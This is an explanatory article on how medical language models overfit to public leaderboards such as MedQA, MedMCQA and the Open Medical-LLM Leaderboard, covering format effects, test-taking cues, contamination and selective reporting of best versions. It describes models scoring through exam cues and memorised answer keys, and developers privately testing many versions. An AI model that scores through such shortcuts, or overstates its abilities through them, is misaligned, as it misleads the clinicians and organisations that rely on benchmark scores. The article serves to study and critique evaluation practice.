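# Overfitting of medical language models to public leaderboards, and what a larger score drop on altered questions shows

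## What are medical leaderboards, and what does it mean to overfit to one?

A medical leaderboard is a public table that ranks language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by their score on fixed sets of medical questions. Most of the questions come from licensing and entrance exams for doctors, and the score is usually accuracy, the percentage of questions a model gets right. Some of the models are general-purpose, and others are medically tuned, which means a developer trained a general-purpose model (the starting model) further on medical text or medical questions.

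A medical leaderboard is useful only if its scores indicate how well models answer questions outside it. A model overfits to a leaderboard when its gains on the leaderboard's questions do not carry over to equivalent questions, which test the same medical content at the same difficulty but differ in wording, layout or origin.

### The four question sets

Four sets of questions appear often in medical leaderboards. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, a collection of questions from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. Leaderboards use the English part, which has 12,723 questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). They come from real exams and mock tests, and all were free to read online. To stay within fair-use law, Jin, Pan and colleagues shuffled the options and deleted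 one wrong option per question at random, leaving four. A typical question describes a short case, as in this invented example: *A 24-year-old woman has had burning urination for two days. She has no fever or back pain, and a urine dipstick is positive for nitrites. Which organism is the most likely cause? (A) Escherichia coli (B) Enterococcus faecalis (C) Staphylococcus saprophyticus (D) Candida albicans.* The answer is A.

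*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains 193,155 questions from Indian postgraduate entrance exams and practice tests for them. These questions also have four options, but they average about 13 words, compared with about 117 in MedQA. An invented example is *Deficiency of which vitamin causes pellagra? (A) thiamine (B) riboflavin (C) niacin (D) cobalamin.* The answer is C.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) uses research articles whose titles are questions. The model receives the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe. An invented item might pair the title *Do text-message reminders reduce missed appointments at an eye clinic?* with an abstract in which 9% of reminded patients missed their appointment, compared with 17% of the rest, so the answer would be yes. Two annotators labelled 1,000 such items, and a single human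 working without the conclusion matched the final label 78.0% of the time.

MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), is a general exam with four-option questions in 57 subjects. Medical leaderboards use six of these subjects: clinical knowledge, medical genetics, anatomy, professional medicine, college biology and college medicine. Here is an invented anatomy question: *Which nerve supplies the diaphragm? (A) vagus (B) phrenic (C) long thoracic (D) accessory.* The answer is B. The professional medicine questions come from USMLE practice material, so they closely resemble those in MedQA.

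The makers of a question set normally divide it into parts called splits. Developers train on the training split. They use the validation split (some papers say "development split") to compare settings and versions. The test split is for the final measurement, which is valid only if nobody has trained on that split or tuned against it.

| Question set | Answer choices | Training | Validation | Test |
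|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (English) | 4 | 10,178 | 1,272 | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | 4 | 182,822 | 4,183 | 6,150 |
| PubMedQA (expert-labelled) | yes / no / maybe | 500, shared with validation | shared | 500 |
| MMLU, six medical subjects | 4 | none (5 worked examples per subject) | small | 1,089 |

Question sets differ in how similar their training and test questions are. MedQA's creators removed duplicates and then split the questions at random, so the training and test questions come from the same sources. Pal and colleagues worried that exams repeat similar questions over the years, so they put mock tests in the training split and kept real exams for validation and test. They also dropped from those two splits any question whose spelling was more than 90% similar to another's. MMLU has no real training split because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure what a model had already learned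 in pretraining, the first and general stage of its training.

### The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard

The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard combined the four sets in one ranking. It opened on 19 April 2024 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared models. According to Hugging Face's launch post, *The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard* (2024), the project behind it is Open Life Science AI, which collects medical datasets and models. Ankit Pal, the first author of MedMCQA, is listed first among the leaderboard's makers.

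Anyone can enter a model. The developer converts the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to a standard file format, checks that a common software library can load them, makes the model public and fills in a form on the website. The leaderboard team then tests the model on the questions and adds its scores to the table. None of the entry requirements concerns the model's training data.

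TachyHealth's *Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard*, a third-party copy of the table from 2025, gives more detail on the scoring. Each model answers the questions without worked examples through a free program, the EleutherAI Language Model Evaluation Harness, although the table also includes some scores from other test conditions. The six MMLU subjects count separately, which makes nine accuracies, and the listed scores show that the headline figure is normally their plain average. The 1,089 MMLU questions therefore account for two thirds of a model's average, and one question in medical genetics, which has only 100, counts as much as about 42 questions in MedMCQA.

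The leaderboard scores MedMCQA on 4,183 questions, which is the size of the validation split. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) notes that the answers to the official test split are not public, which is presumably why the leaderboard uses the validation split. So for MedMCQA, the leaderboard ranks models on questions that developers may legitimately use to choose between versions of a model.

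The leaderboard has most likely gone dormant without anyone shutting it down, though this is hard to confirm. In March 2025 its code page, Open Life Science AI's *open_medical_llm_leaderboard*, listed the site as running, and the latest edit was about a month old. A user's duplicate from later that year, Hugging Face's *open_medical_llm_leaderboard*, shows no newer change to the original code. In August 2026 the project's own page, Open Life Science AI's *A collection of datasets for Medical Domain*, still hosted the leaderboard's requests and results and had no closure notice.

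Medical leaderboards are still active, though. By April 2026, Harvard Medical School's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* covered 107 models on 87 tasks built from clinical text. A month later, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) presented a leaderboard of 61 models on 30 benchmarks in *Medmarks*, partly because they considered the older collections too easy for current models. Some leaderboards still use the older question sets to rank models. Flower's *Medical LLM Leaderboard*, which has an entry from January 2026, invites teams to fine-tune a model on medical tasks and "secure your spot", then ranks the models by their average score on PubMedQA, MedMCQA, MedQA and a fourth set called CareQA.

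### How developers tune a model for medicine

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict missing or upcoming words across a very large body of text. *Continued pretraining* extends this training to medical text, and it requires no exam questions or answer key. For example, BioBERT, an early medical model that served as a baseline for both PubMedQA and MedMCQA, was made by further training a general model called BERT on the abstracts and full texts of biomedical articles.

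In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with the answers the model should give, and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. An answer can be a single letter or a page of reasoning that ends in one. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) describes Med-Gemini, a medical version of Google's Gemini. The researchers had the model write out reasoning for training questions, discarded any reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, and trained the model on the rest. They repeated this until the score stopped rising. The procedure added 3.2 points on MedQA.

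In *reinforcement fine-tuning* (RFT), the model produces its own answers instead of copying examples. A program scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Multiple-choice questions suit this method well because the program only has to compare the chosen option with the answer key. For use in RFT, Warner and colleagues packaged eight question sets that have official training splits, including MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA. To demonstrate, they trained a small Qwen model on MedMCQA and two other sets.

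All of this is permitted. MedQA includes 10,178 questions published for training, and Pal and colleagues fine-tuned their own baseline models on MedMCQA's training split. *Contamination*, by contrast, is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because the questions are on public websites and developers collect pretraining text from the web in bulk. A model can also overfit without contamination, through permitted training.

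### Four things people call overfitting

The simplest form of overfitting is memorising test items. This requires contamination, meaning that the test items appeared in the training data. A model trained on the question about the 24-year-old woman and its answer can reproduce "A" without working anything out. Its score may then be a very poor guide to how it would handle the next patient with the same infection.

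A model can also learn habits peculiar to one question set, even if it has never seen the test questions. In PubMedQA's expert-labelled items, 55.2% of the answers are "yes", so a model that always answers "yes" scores more than 20 points above random guessing among the three choices. Training on PubMedQA can teach a model to favour "yes" along with any biomedicine it learns. That habit helps on the test split, where the proportions of answers are similar, but not on a set with a different balance of answers.

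A model may also depend on the answer format. For example, it may pick niacin from a list because the other three vitamins look wrong, yet fail to name niacin without the list. This is a weakness because patients' problems don't come with answer options. But it counts as overfitting only to the extent that tuning on multiple-choice questions made it worse, since the model may have had the same dependence before tuning.

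Finally, a developer can overfit by choosing among versions of a model according to their test scores, even if nothing is wrong with the training. Suppose a developer makes ten versions, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and runs them all on MedQA's 1,273 test questions. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,273), or about 1.3 points. If the ten results were independent, the best would score about two points above the true accuracy on average. In practice the gain is smaller, because versions of one model share many of their errors. A separate validation split is meant to prevent this by letting the developer choose a version on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another.

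The four are worth distinguishing because different tests reveal them. Rewording a question can make a model that memorised it answer wrongly, but may not reveal a bias towards answering "yes". Removing the answer options reveals dependence on the question format. A version that scored highest by luck may show no unusual drop on altered questions, because it still knows the facts they test. Its advantage disappears only on new questions about other facts.

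### Altered items, drop and flip rate

An *altered item*, often called "perturbed" in papers, is a benchmark question whose wording, options or format a researcher has changed in a way that keeps the correct response known. In the pellagra question, a researcher might move niacin from C to A, add a fifth vitamin, or remove the options and ask for the vitamin's name.

Suppose a medically tuned model answers 90 of 100 original questions correctly and 80 of the altered versions. Its *drop* is 10 percentage points, because 15 of the 90 correct answers became wrong and 5 of the 10 wrong answers became right. Its *flip rate* is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, which is 15 out of 90, or 16.7%. Two models can have the same drop but different flip rates, because the drop subtracts newly correct answers from newly wrong ones.

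A drop alone is weak evidence of overfitting, since the altered questions may simply be harder. Comparing the tuned model's drop with the starting model's on the same items helps account for this. If the starting model falls from 80 correct answers to 74, its drop is 6 points. If the tuned model drops 10 points, its *excess drop* is 10 minus 6, or 4 points.

### How close models are to the ceiling

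When Jin and colleagues published MedQA in 2020, the best method they tried answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly. By January 2025, *MedXpertQA* (2025) listed 96.0% for OpenAI's o1. In October 2026, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues ran 15 configurations of current text-generating models on all 1,273 test questions, and the best reached 96.86% (*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, 2026). The set-ups differ somewhat, but the top score has risen by less than a percentage point in 21 months. MMLU is in a similar state. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), several leading models have passed 90%, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score.

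The best model in October 2026 scored 96.86% on MedQA, missing 40 questions, and flaws in the test leave even less room for real improvement. The Med-Gemini researchers had at least three US physicians re-examine every test question. The physicians unanimously judged that 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information such as a figure, 2.9% probably had a wrong answer in the key, and 0.7% had more than one defensible answer. Freyer and colleagues, using a looser criterion, flagged 108 questions that might be missing an image. The probable errors in the key alone affect about 37 questions. A doctor who never made a mistake would disagree with the key on those and score roughly 97%. To score much higher, a model would have to agree with the key where physicians think it is wrong, and memorising the key is one way to do that.

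Sampling error also makes close scores hard to rank. At 95% accuracy, a test of 1,273 questions has a margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. Two models one point apart differ by about 13 questions, and a different draw of questions from the same exams could reverse their order. In the 2026 tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, the best MedQA score was 94.66%, and the confidence intervals of the top four models overlapped.

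Scores are also close together below the top. In TachyHealth's copy of the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard, 21 entries have an average between 70 and 71, with a typical gap of about 0.05 points between neighbours. One more correct answer in medical genetics raises a model's average by 0.11 points.

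## How can training on medical questions raise a score more than it raises medical knowledge?

On a leaderboard where neighbouring models differ by a few hundredths of a point, even a one-point gain is valuable, and fine-tuning on medical questions often adds far more. Some of that gain comes from better medical knowledge, but some comes from learning things that help only with exam questions, because the training rewards right answers however the model arrives at them.

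### What the training rewards

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. For a prompt x and a target answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, SFT reduces this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to each token of the target answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss is small when these probabilities are high.

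The target for the pellagra question is the single letter C (niacin). A starting model might already favour niacin, so that when it opens its answer with a letter, the letter is C 70% of the time. But it might open with a letter only 3% of the time, and usually open with a sentence about vitamins. The probability of the target would then be 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.021, and the loss would be 3.86. If the model learned always to open with a letter, the probability would rise to 0.7 and the loss would fall to 0.36. Learning enough about pellagra to raise the 0.7 to 0.95 would bring the loss down to 0.05. More than 90% of the improvement in this example therefore comes from learning how to answer, which can happen without any change in the model's medical knowledge.

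The model can also make C more likely by learning exam writers' habits, such as how they word a wrong option, or by storing the question together with its answer. The loss falls either way. When the target is a page of reasoning, the final letter is only one token among hundreds or thousands, so most of the training goes into imitating how the reasoning is written. RFT has a similar weakness, because if the program checks only the chosen option, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound diagnosis.

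The SFT loss formula also has no term for preserving abilities the model had before training. A model can lose its ability to answer in whatever form the user requests, and the loss will not reflect this unless the training examples require that ability.

### Knowing an answer and delivering it

Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, measured how much of this carries over from one answer format to another. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with about seven billion weights, and used 19,778 questions from the training splits of MedQA and MedMCQA. For SFT, they had a larger Qwen model write a reasoned answer to each question and kept only the responses whose final answer was correct.

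In the multiple-choice test, a model had to put its chosen option in a marked box, and a program compared it with the key. For the open-answer test, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the questions so they could be answered without options, and later judged whether each answer meant the same as the key. The scores below are average accuracies over MedQA, MedMCQA, the text questions of MedXpertQA and the health questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Unlike the "plain" prompt, the "reasoning" prompt included an instruction to think before answering.

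| Model | Prompt | Multiple choice | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | plain | 13.4% | 43.2% |
| Starting model | reasoning | 31.2% | 43.4% |
| SFT on multiple choice | plain | 39.6% | 48.0% |
| SFT on multiple choice | reasoning | 41.5% | 47.6% |
| SFT on open answers | plain | 37.7% | 46.6% |
| SFT on ranked lists | plain | 10.7% | 1.2% |
| RFT on multiple choice | reasoning | 39.3% | 46.3% |
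| AlphaMed (RFT, another team) | plain | 40.5% | 9.5% |
| AlphaMed (RFT, another team) | reasoning | 37.5% | 24.5% |

With the plain prompt, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on multiple-choice questions raised the multiple-choice score by 26 points and the open-answer score by 5. The two tests cover much the same medical knowledge, so if the training had mainly taught medicine, the two gains should have been closer.

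The starting model's 13.4% is strange. On MedQA alone it scored 18.0%, which is worse than guessing, yet it answered 45.9% of the open versions correctly. Nearly every MedQA question had an open version, and a model that can name a disease without seeing the options should usually be able to pick it from them. So on roughly 28 of every 100 MedQA questions, the starting model seems to have lost the point for a reason other than missing knowledge.

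Unreadable answers are the most likely reason. An answer counted as wrong if the program found no valid option in the box. The study's results tables don't report how many answers were unreadable, but the number can be roughly estimated from the accuracies. The starting model scored 49.1% on MedQA with the reasoning prompt. If its readable answers to the plain prompt were equally accurate, only about 37% of its answers to the plain prompt were readable.

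Other results in the study fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family, did worse on open answers (35.7%) but much better on multiple choice (29.6%), so the difference in their multiple-choice scores can't reflect a difference in medical knowledge. SFT on open answers raised the model's multiple-choice score by 24 points, even though it gave the model no practice at choosing among options. The reasoning prompt added 18 points to the starting model's multiple-choice score without training, but barely changed its open-answer score. Changing the prompt could therefore have produced about two thirds of the 26-point gain.

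With the reasoning prompt for both models, SFT on multiple choice added 10 points on multiple-choice questions and 4 on open answers. Format may still explain part of the remaining difference. The starting model's multiple-choice answers to the reasoning prompt averaged 2,393 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,355, which suggests that many reached the 8,192-token limit.

A model may also learn a fact well enough to pick it from a list before it can produce it unprompted. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed individual facts through a model's pretraining. Once the model could retrieve a fact in some other question format, it could also retrieve it in multiple choice by the expected point in training 72.3% of the time, compared with 49.7% for open questions. Training that gets a model only as far as recognising answers would raise its exam score more than it would help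 anyone asking an open question.

The study's MedMCQA scores look wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model at the time, scored 94.3% on MedQA but 18.8% on MedMCQA, which is below chance for four options. The researchers used MedMCQA's official test split, whose answers are not public, so they probably scored the models against an invalid key. Leaving MedMCQA out of both averages makes the contrast larger, with SFT on multiple choice adding 32 points in that format and 6 on open answers.

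### When tuning costs a model other formats

In the same study, SFT on multiple-choice exam questions also helped the model with other question formats. It improved on open answers and did better when asked for a ranked list of possible answers. The correct answer appeared somewhere in its list for 57.7% of questions, up from 40.0% for the starting model, although its lists were often very long and repetitive.

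The model trained with SFT on ranked lists put the correct answer in its list for 48.9% of questions, so it clearly hadn't lost its medical knowledge. But it scored 1.2% on open answers, because it kept writing lists when the prompt asked for a single answer, and the program could not extract one. Before this training, the model could usually follow an instruction about how to answer an open question. Two passes through about 9,700 examples that all ended in lists were enough to override that skill.

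RFT can do similar damage. AlphaMed's developers trained the same starting model on the same questions, using RFT without SFT. With the plain prompt, AlphaMed had the best multiple-choice score in the table, 40.5%, but its open-answer score was 9.5%, about 34 points below the starting model's. The reasoning prompt raised its open-answer score to 24.5%, still far below the starting model's original score.

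It is unclear why AlphaMed was so badly affected. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues ran their own RFT on the same multiple-choice questions, their model scored 46.3% on open answers. They suggest AlphaMed may differ because it trained for roughly twice as many steps, or because their reward gave credit for layout as well as for the right option. But when they doubled their training steps or removed the credit for layout, the open-answer score stayed between 45% and 47%. Neither difference alone seems to explain AlphaMed's result.

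AlphaMed probably still had much of its medical knowledge. After the researchers gave it further RFT on open questions, its open-answer score rose to 38.4%, while its multiple-choice score stayed close to its earlier level, at 41.7%. If the extra training had mainly supplied missing medical knowledge, the multiple-choice score should have risen more.

Two other medical models, m1 and HuatuoGPT-o1, were built on the same Qwen model. m1 was trained by SFT on the written reasoning of a stronger model, and scored 39.3% on multiple choice and 39.0% on open answers. HuatuoGPT-o1 was trained on reasoning that its developers had constructed through a multi-step pipeline. It scored 17.8% on multiple choice and 3.8% on open answers, and often did not follow the required format. So SFT on medical questions does not reliably make a model dependent on one format, and a model can become dependent without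 it. The layout and style of the training answers seem to matter at least as much as the training method.

### Practice on the form of a test

Unreadable answers matter less on the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard because, for multiple-choice questions, its evaluation program normally compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options instead of reading a written answer. But practice at multiple choice can still raise a score under this method.

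*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) named this problem. "Training on the test task" means using knowledge of how a test works to train a model, without using the test's own questions. Examples include adding question-and-answer templates to the pretraining text, or choosing that text by its effect on benchmark scores. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but object that developers do it to different degrees, which makes their models' scores hard to compare.

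One study used the same evaluation program to test 56 general-purpose models on MMLU, the exam that supplies two thirds of a model's average on the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For a given amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Then the researchers trained every model on the same practice data. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training splits of other benchmarks. After three passes through it, the older and newer models' scores no longer differed significantly. The newer models gained comparatively little, presumably because they had already been trained on similar data.

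Newer models may differ from older ones in many ways, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the gap among older models. They gave practice questions to only some of these models, which then outscored the rest by about as much as the newer models had. When they gave all of these models further practice, the gap disappeared.

The most useful experiment for medical exams changed the format of the questions and kept their content. The researchers scored MMLU in "cloze" form, in which a program checks which option's text the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without showing the model the list of options. In this form, newer models had no significant advantage over older ones. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, old and new models also did about equally well in cloze form, but a large gap opened when the researchers rewrote the questions as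 lettered multiple choice.

If the newer models had only memorised MMLU's questions, the same gap should not have appeared when two different benchmarks were rewritten. The researchers conclude that newer models score higher on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, not necessarily because they "know more". After equal practice, models also moved in the MMLU rankings, by 4.8 positions on average and by 16 in one case.

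None of these models was medically tuned, and the study covers models from 2024 and earlier, but the same confusion can arise when comparing a medical model with its starting model. If only the medical model has trained on thousands of multiple-choice questions, any gain from practice with the format will look like a gain in medical knowledge. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends giving all models the same training before a test by default. The problem should be smaller if the starting model has already practised multiple choice heavily, because it has less to gain from the format.

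### Exam habits and an invented organ

A model can also learn what right and wrong options tend to look like. This is hard to detect with real medical questions, since a correct answer could come from knowledge or guesswork. In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out knowledge by inventing an organ, the Glianorex.

A physician wrote a short description of the organ, including its anatomy, hormones, diseases and diagnostic tests. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two general-purpose models, each expanded the description into a textbook of about 35,000 words and then wrote USMLE-style four-option questions from it. Together they produced 488 questions, which they also translated into French. The tested models had no access to the textbooks.

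A test-taker who knows nothing about the Glianorex should score about 25%. Two physicians each answered a sample of 100 English questions and got 27%. The language models averaged 63.8%, and the best, GPT-4o, scored above 70% in English.

The researchers then looked at how one model, DeepSeek-V3, did this. It scored 70.1% with the full questions and 46.5% when it saw only the options, so the options alone contained substantial clues to the answers. In its written reasoning, it sometimes applied facts about real autoimmune diseases to the invented ones. It also openly used exam tactics, in one case reasoning that highly specific answers "are often correct when other choices are generic".

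Two of the models were medically tuned versions of Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model. The developers of Meerkat trained it only on multiple-choice questions, some of them generated from medical textbooks. Internist.ai's training combined such questions with medical textbooks and general text. Pooling the questions from both generators gives these approximate scores:

| Model | English | French |
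|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (starting model) | 57% | 53% |
| Meerkat | 62% | 49% |
| Internist.ai | 63% | 60% |

Medical training cannot have taught either model anything about an organ that does not exist, so the tuned models' lead in English must come from something more general. Better medical reasoning should also help in French, because the French questions describe the same patients and diseases, but Meerkat led only in English, the language of its training questions. Its lead therefore looks more like familiarity with how English exam questions are written.

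Training without French may instead have made Meerkat's French worse and hidden a real improvement in reasoning, as Griot and colleagues acknowledge. They also say that neither tuned model kept its English advantage in French, but in their detailed results Internist.ai led Mistral-7B by about as much in French as in English. Internist.ai's more varied training may have protected it.

The differences are also small. With 488 questions, two models would need to score about 6 points apart to rule out chance, treating their errors as independent. Only Internist.ai's lead in French exceeds that threshold, and only barely. The comparison between languages is therefore fairly weak evidence that Meerkat learned test-taking.

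The larger objection is to the 63.8% average, because language models wrote the textbooks and both the right and wrong answers, and may have left cues that other language models can use. One published question describes a night-shift worker who exercises little, eats badly and drinks often, and asks for the best course of action. The correct option includes a supplement, an exercise plan, giving up alcohol, a more regular body clock and stress management. A reader can match these to the patient's habits without knowing what the Glianorex does.

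As precautions, the researchers used two models to write the questions, shuffled the options and had physicians review samples. They also found no sign that DeepSeek-V3 was simply choosing longer options. But these steps don't remove every cue that questions from two similar models might share. The physicians' low scores don't show whether such cues remained, because the physicians said they had resorted to guessing. Meerkat may have had a particular advantage, because its training included machine-written questions.

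The Glianorex scores show that models can do well on some medical-looking questions without the relevant knowledge. They don't show how much of a model's MedQA score comes from the same tactics, because real exam writers may leave fewer or different cues. Among the models tested, those with higher MedQA scores tended to score higher on the English Glianorex questions, and MedQA scores accounted for about 60% of the variation in those scores. But a generally more capable model would probably do better on both, even if it used no such tactics on MedQA.

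### Remembered questions and favourite facts

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually goes over the same questions more than once, and a model can reduce its loss by memorising the answer to each. If the training data contains test questions, the memorised answers directly raise the test score. There is separate evidence of this contamination. Without contamination, a memorised answer helps only when a test question closely resembles a training question.

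MedQA's training and test questions cover the same facts more often than the separate splits might suggest, because the splits share their sources and exam writers return to the same diseases. For example, a training question might ask which vitamin deficiency causes pellagra, while a test question describes a patient with dermatitis, diarrhoea and dementia and asks what is missing from the diet. The two share almost no words, so a filter for similar wording would keep both. A model that has memorised only the letter of the first answer gains nothing on the second question, but a model that has learned the link between niacin and pellagra may gain a point.

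That point reflects real medical knowledge, but it can still make the model look more knowledgeable than it is, because exams rely heavily on a limited set of frequently tested facts. Training on thousands of past questions teaches those facts first, so the score on the next exam rises faster than the model's knowledge of other things a doctor might ask about.

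## How does competing for rank distort comparisons between medical models?

A medical model can rise on a leaderboard without learning any medicine, or even any exam habits. Its developer might make many versions and enter the one that happened to score best, or compare its model with rivals tested under worse conditions. According to *Taxonomy Portraits* (Nagarajan, Klotzman and colleagues, 2025), leaderboard ranks influence which models health care organisations adopt, so these practices can affect those decisions as well as a developer's reputation.

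### Choosing the best of many versions

The more versions of a model a developer tests, the more the best score is likely to overstate that version's accuracy. If 20 versions each have a true accuracy of 80%, each score on MedQA's 1,273 test questions has a standard error, or typical distance from the true accuracy, of about 1.1 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 1.87 standard errors too high on average, so the developer would enter a model that looks about 2 points better than it is.

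Shared errors reduce this figure. If the test happens to contain a lot of questions that suit all the versions, every score rises together, and choosing among them brings no extra advantage. Only the luck that differs between versions matters. If r is the correlation between two versions' results across the questions, then:

overstatement = standard error × √(1 − r) × m

Here m is 1.16 for 5 versions, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. Two versions with 80% accuracy and independent errors would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. If that share is 95% instead, r is about 0.84 and the overstatement shrinks by 60%.

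| Versions tried | Overstatement, independent errors | Overstatement, results match on 95% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 points | 0.5 points |
| 20 | 2.1 points | 0.8 points |
| 100 | 2.8 points | 1.1 points |

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured this kind of agreement among 66 models that classify photographs from ImageNet, a large image benchmark. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6, which would reduce the best-of-20 figure from 2.1 points to 1.3. The 66 models varied in design, so versions of a single medical model probably agree more.

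Versions also tend to differ in true accuracy. The top scorer is therefore likely to be a better model as well as a luckier one, so part of its lead is real.

Luck has a large effect on the Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard because small question sets count heavily in its average. For a model with 70% accuracy on all nine parts, the average has a standard error of about 1.0 point. The error would be about half that if each of the roughly 7,000 questions counted equally. TachyHealth's copy of the table has 21 entries between 70 and 71, so a one-point gain by chance could move a model past about 20 others.

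The leaderboard run by Flower lists several entries from the same team, so it shows the spread in scores between versions, which is rarely visible. On 12 April 2025, one team entered two models tuned from the same starting model. They averaged 63.12 and 60.75, and rank second and ninth. The difference may be partly real, since the team could have used different settings. But if the team had entered only the better model, readers of the table would not have known about the other.

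### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this kind of selection comes from outside medicine. Chatbot Arena ranks general-purpose models using votes from users, who write a prompt and choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies could privately test many versions on the leaderboard and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

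To see how much this could help, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Then they entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can keep the higher score and discard the lower one still benefits from noise. LMArena also says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Several of the *Leaderboard Illusion* researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

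The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues report two simulated gains: about 50 points from testing 20 versions, and about 100 points from testing 10. LMArena points out that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On the Arena's scale, an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of votes against an otherwise equal model.

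LMArena adds that the advantage fades as new users vote on the released model. Medical leaderboards with fixed questions lack this correction. MedQA gets no new questions, so running the chosen version again would largely reproduce its lucky score. Medical developers also don't need special access, because they can download the test questions with their answers and try as many versions as they can afford to run. The leaderboard's entry form has no field for the number of versions tried, and there seems to be no reliable count.

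Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data helps only on the Arena. They fine-tuned three copies of a model with seven billion weights on mixes with different shares of Arena data. As that share increased from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the Arena. Its MMLU score fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

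The researchers interpret this as overfitting. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam and ArenaHard tests open-ended conversation, so a model could get better at conversation in general without improving on MMLU. New conversational prompts from another source would have been a fairer check. LMArena also objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, while people vote on the Arena itself.

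### Why reused test sets lasted in other fields

Statistical theory allows for errors much larger than a point or two. Mania and colleagues explain that if developers fix k models in advance and test them on n questions, the largest error grows roughly in proportion to √(log k / n). But if developers use earlier scores to design each new model, the error can grow as fast as √(k / n). Going from 20 models to 2,000 would multiply the first quantity by about 1.6 and the second by 10.

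Some early evidence seemed to support the pessimistic view. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cited Kaggle, a company that runs prediction competitions, as a place where reusing a test set led to overfitting. Entrants see their scores on a public leaderboard during a competition, and the organisers then rank them on fresh data. According to the paper, the two scores often differed significantly.

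However, a more systematic 2019 study of about a hundred Kaggle competitions, by Roelofs and colleagues, found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes its authors as "deeply surprised" by this, and notes that public Kaggle scores predicted the final order remarkably well.

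Recht and colleagues found a similar result for ImageNet in 2019, when they collected new test images by following the original procedure and tested existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of the fall to differences between the old and new images. So a large drop on new test items can occur with little or no overfitting.

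Several things may have protected these benchmarks. Mania and colleagues showed that models made similar errors. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives another reason. A test set is harder to exploit when each item has many possible answers, as in ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

Medical leaderboards have less of this protection. Their questions usually offer three or four choices. MedQA also has only 1,273 test questions, compared with ImageNet's 50,000 images, so at equal accuracy MedQA scores have a standard error about six times as large. Kaggle entrants could not see the answers used for the final ranking, but for a language model, MedQA's answers may have been in its pretraining text. The Kaggle and ImageNet studies therefore offer little reassurance about contamination.

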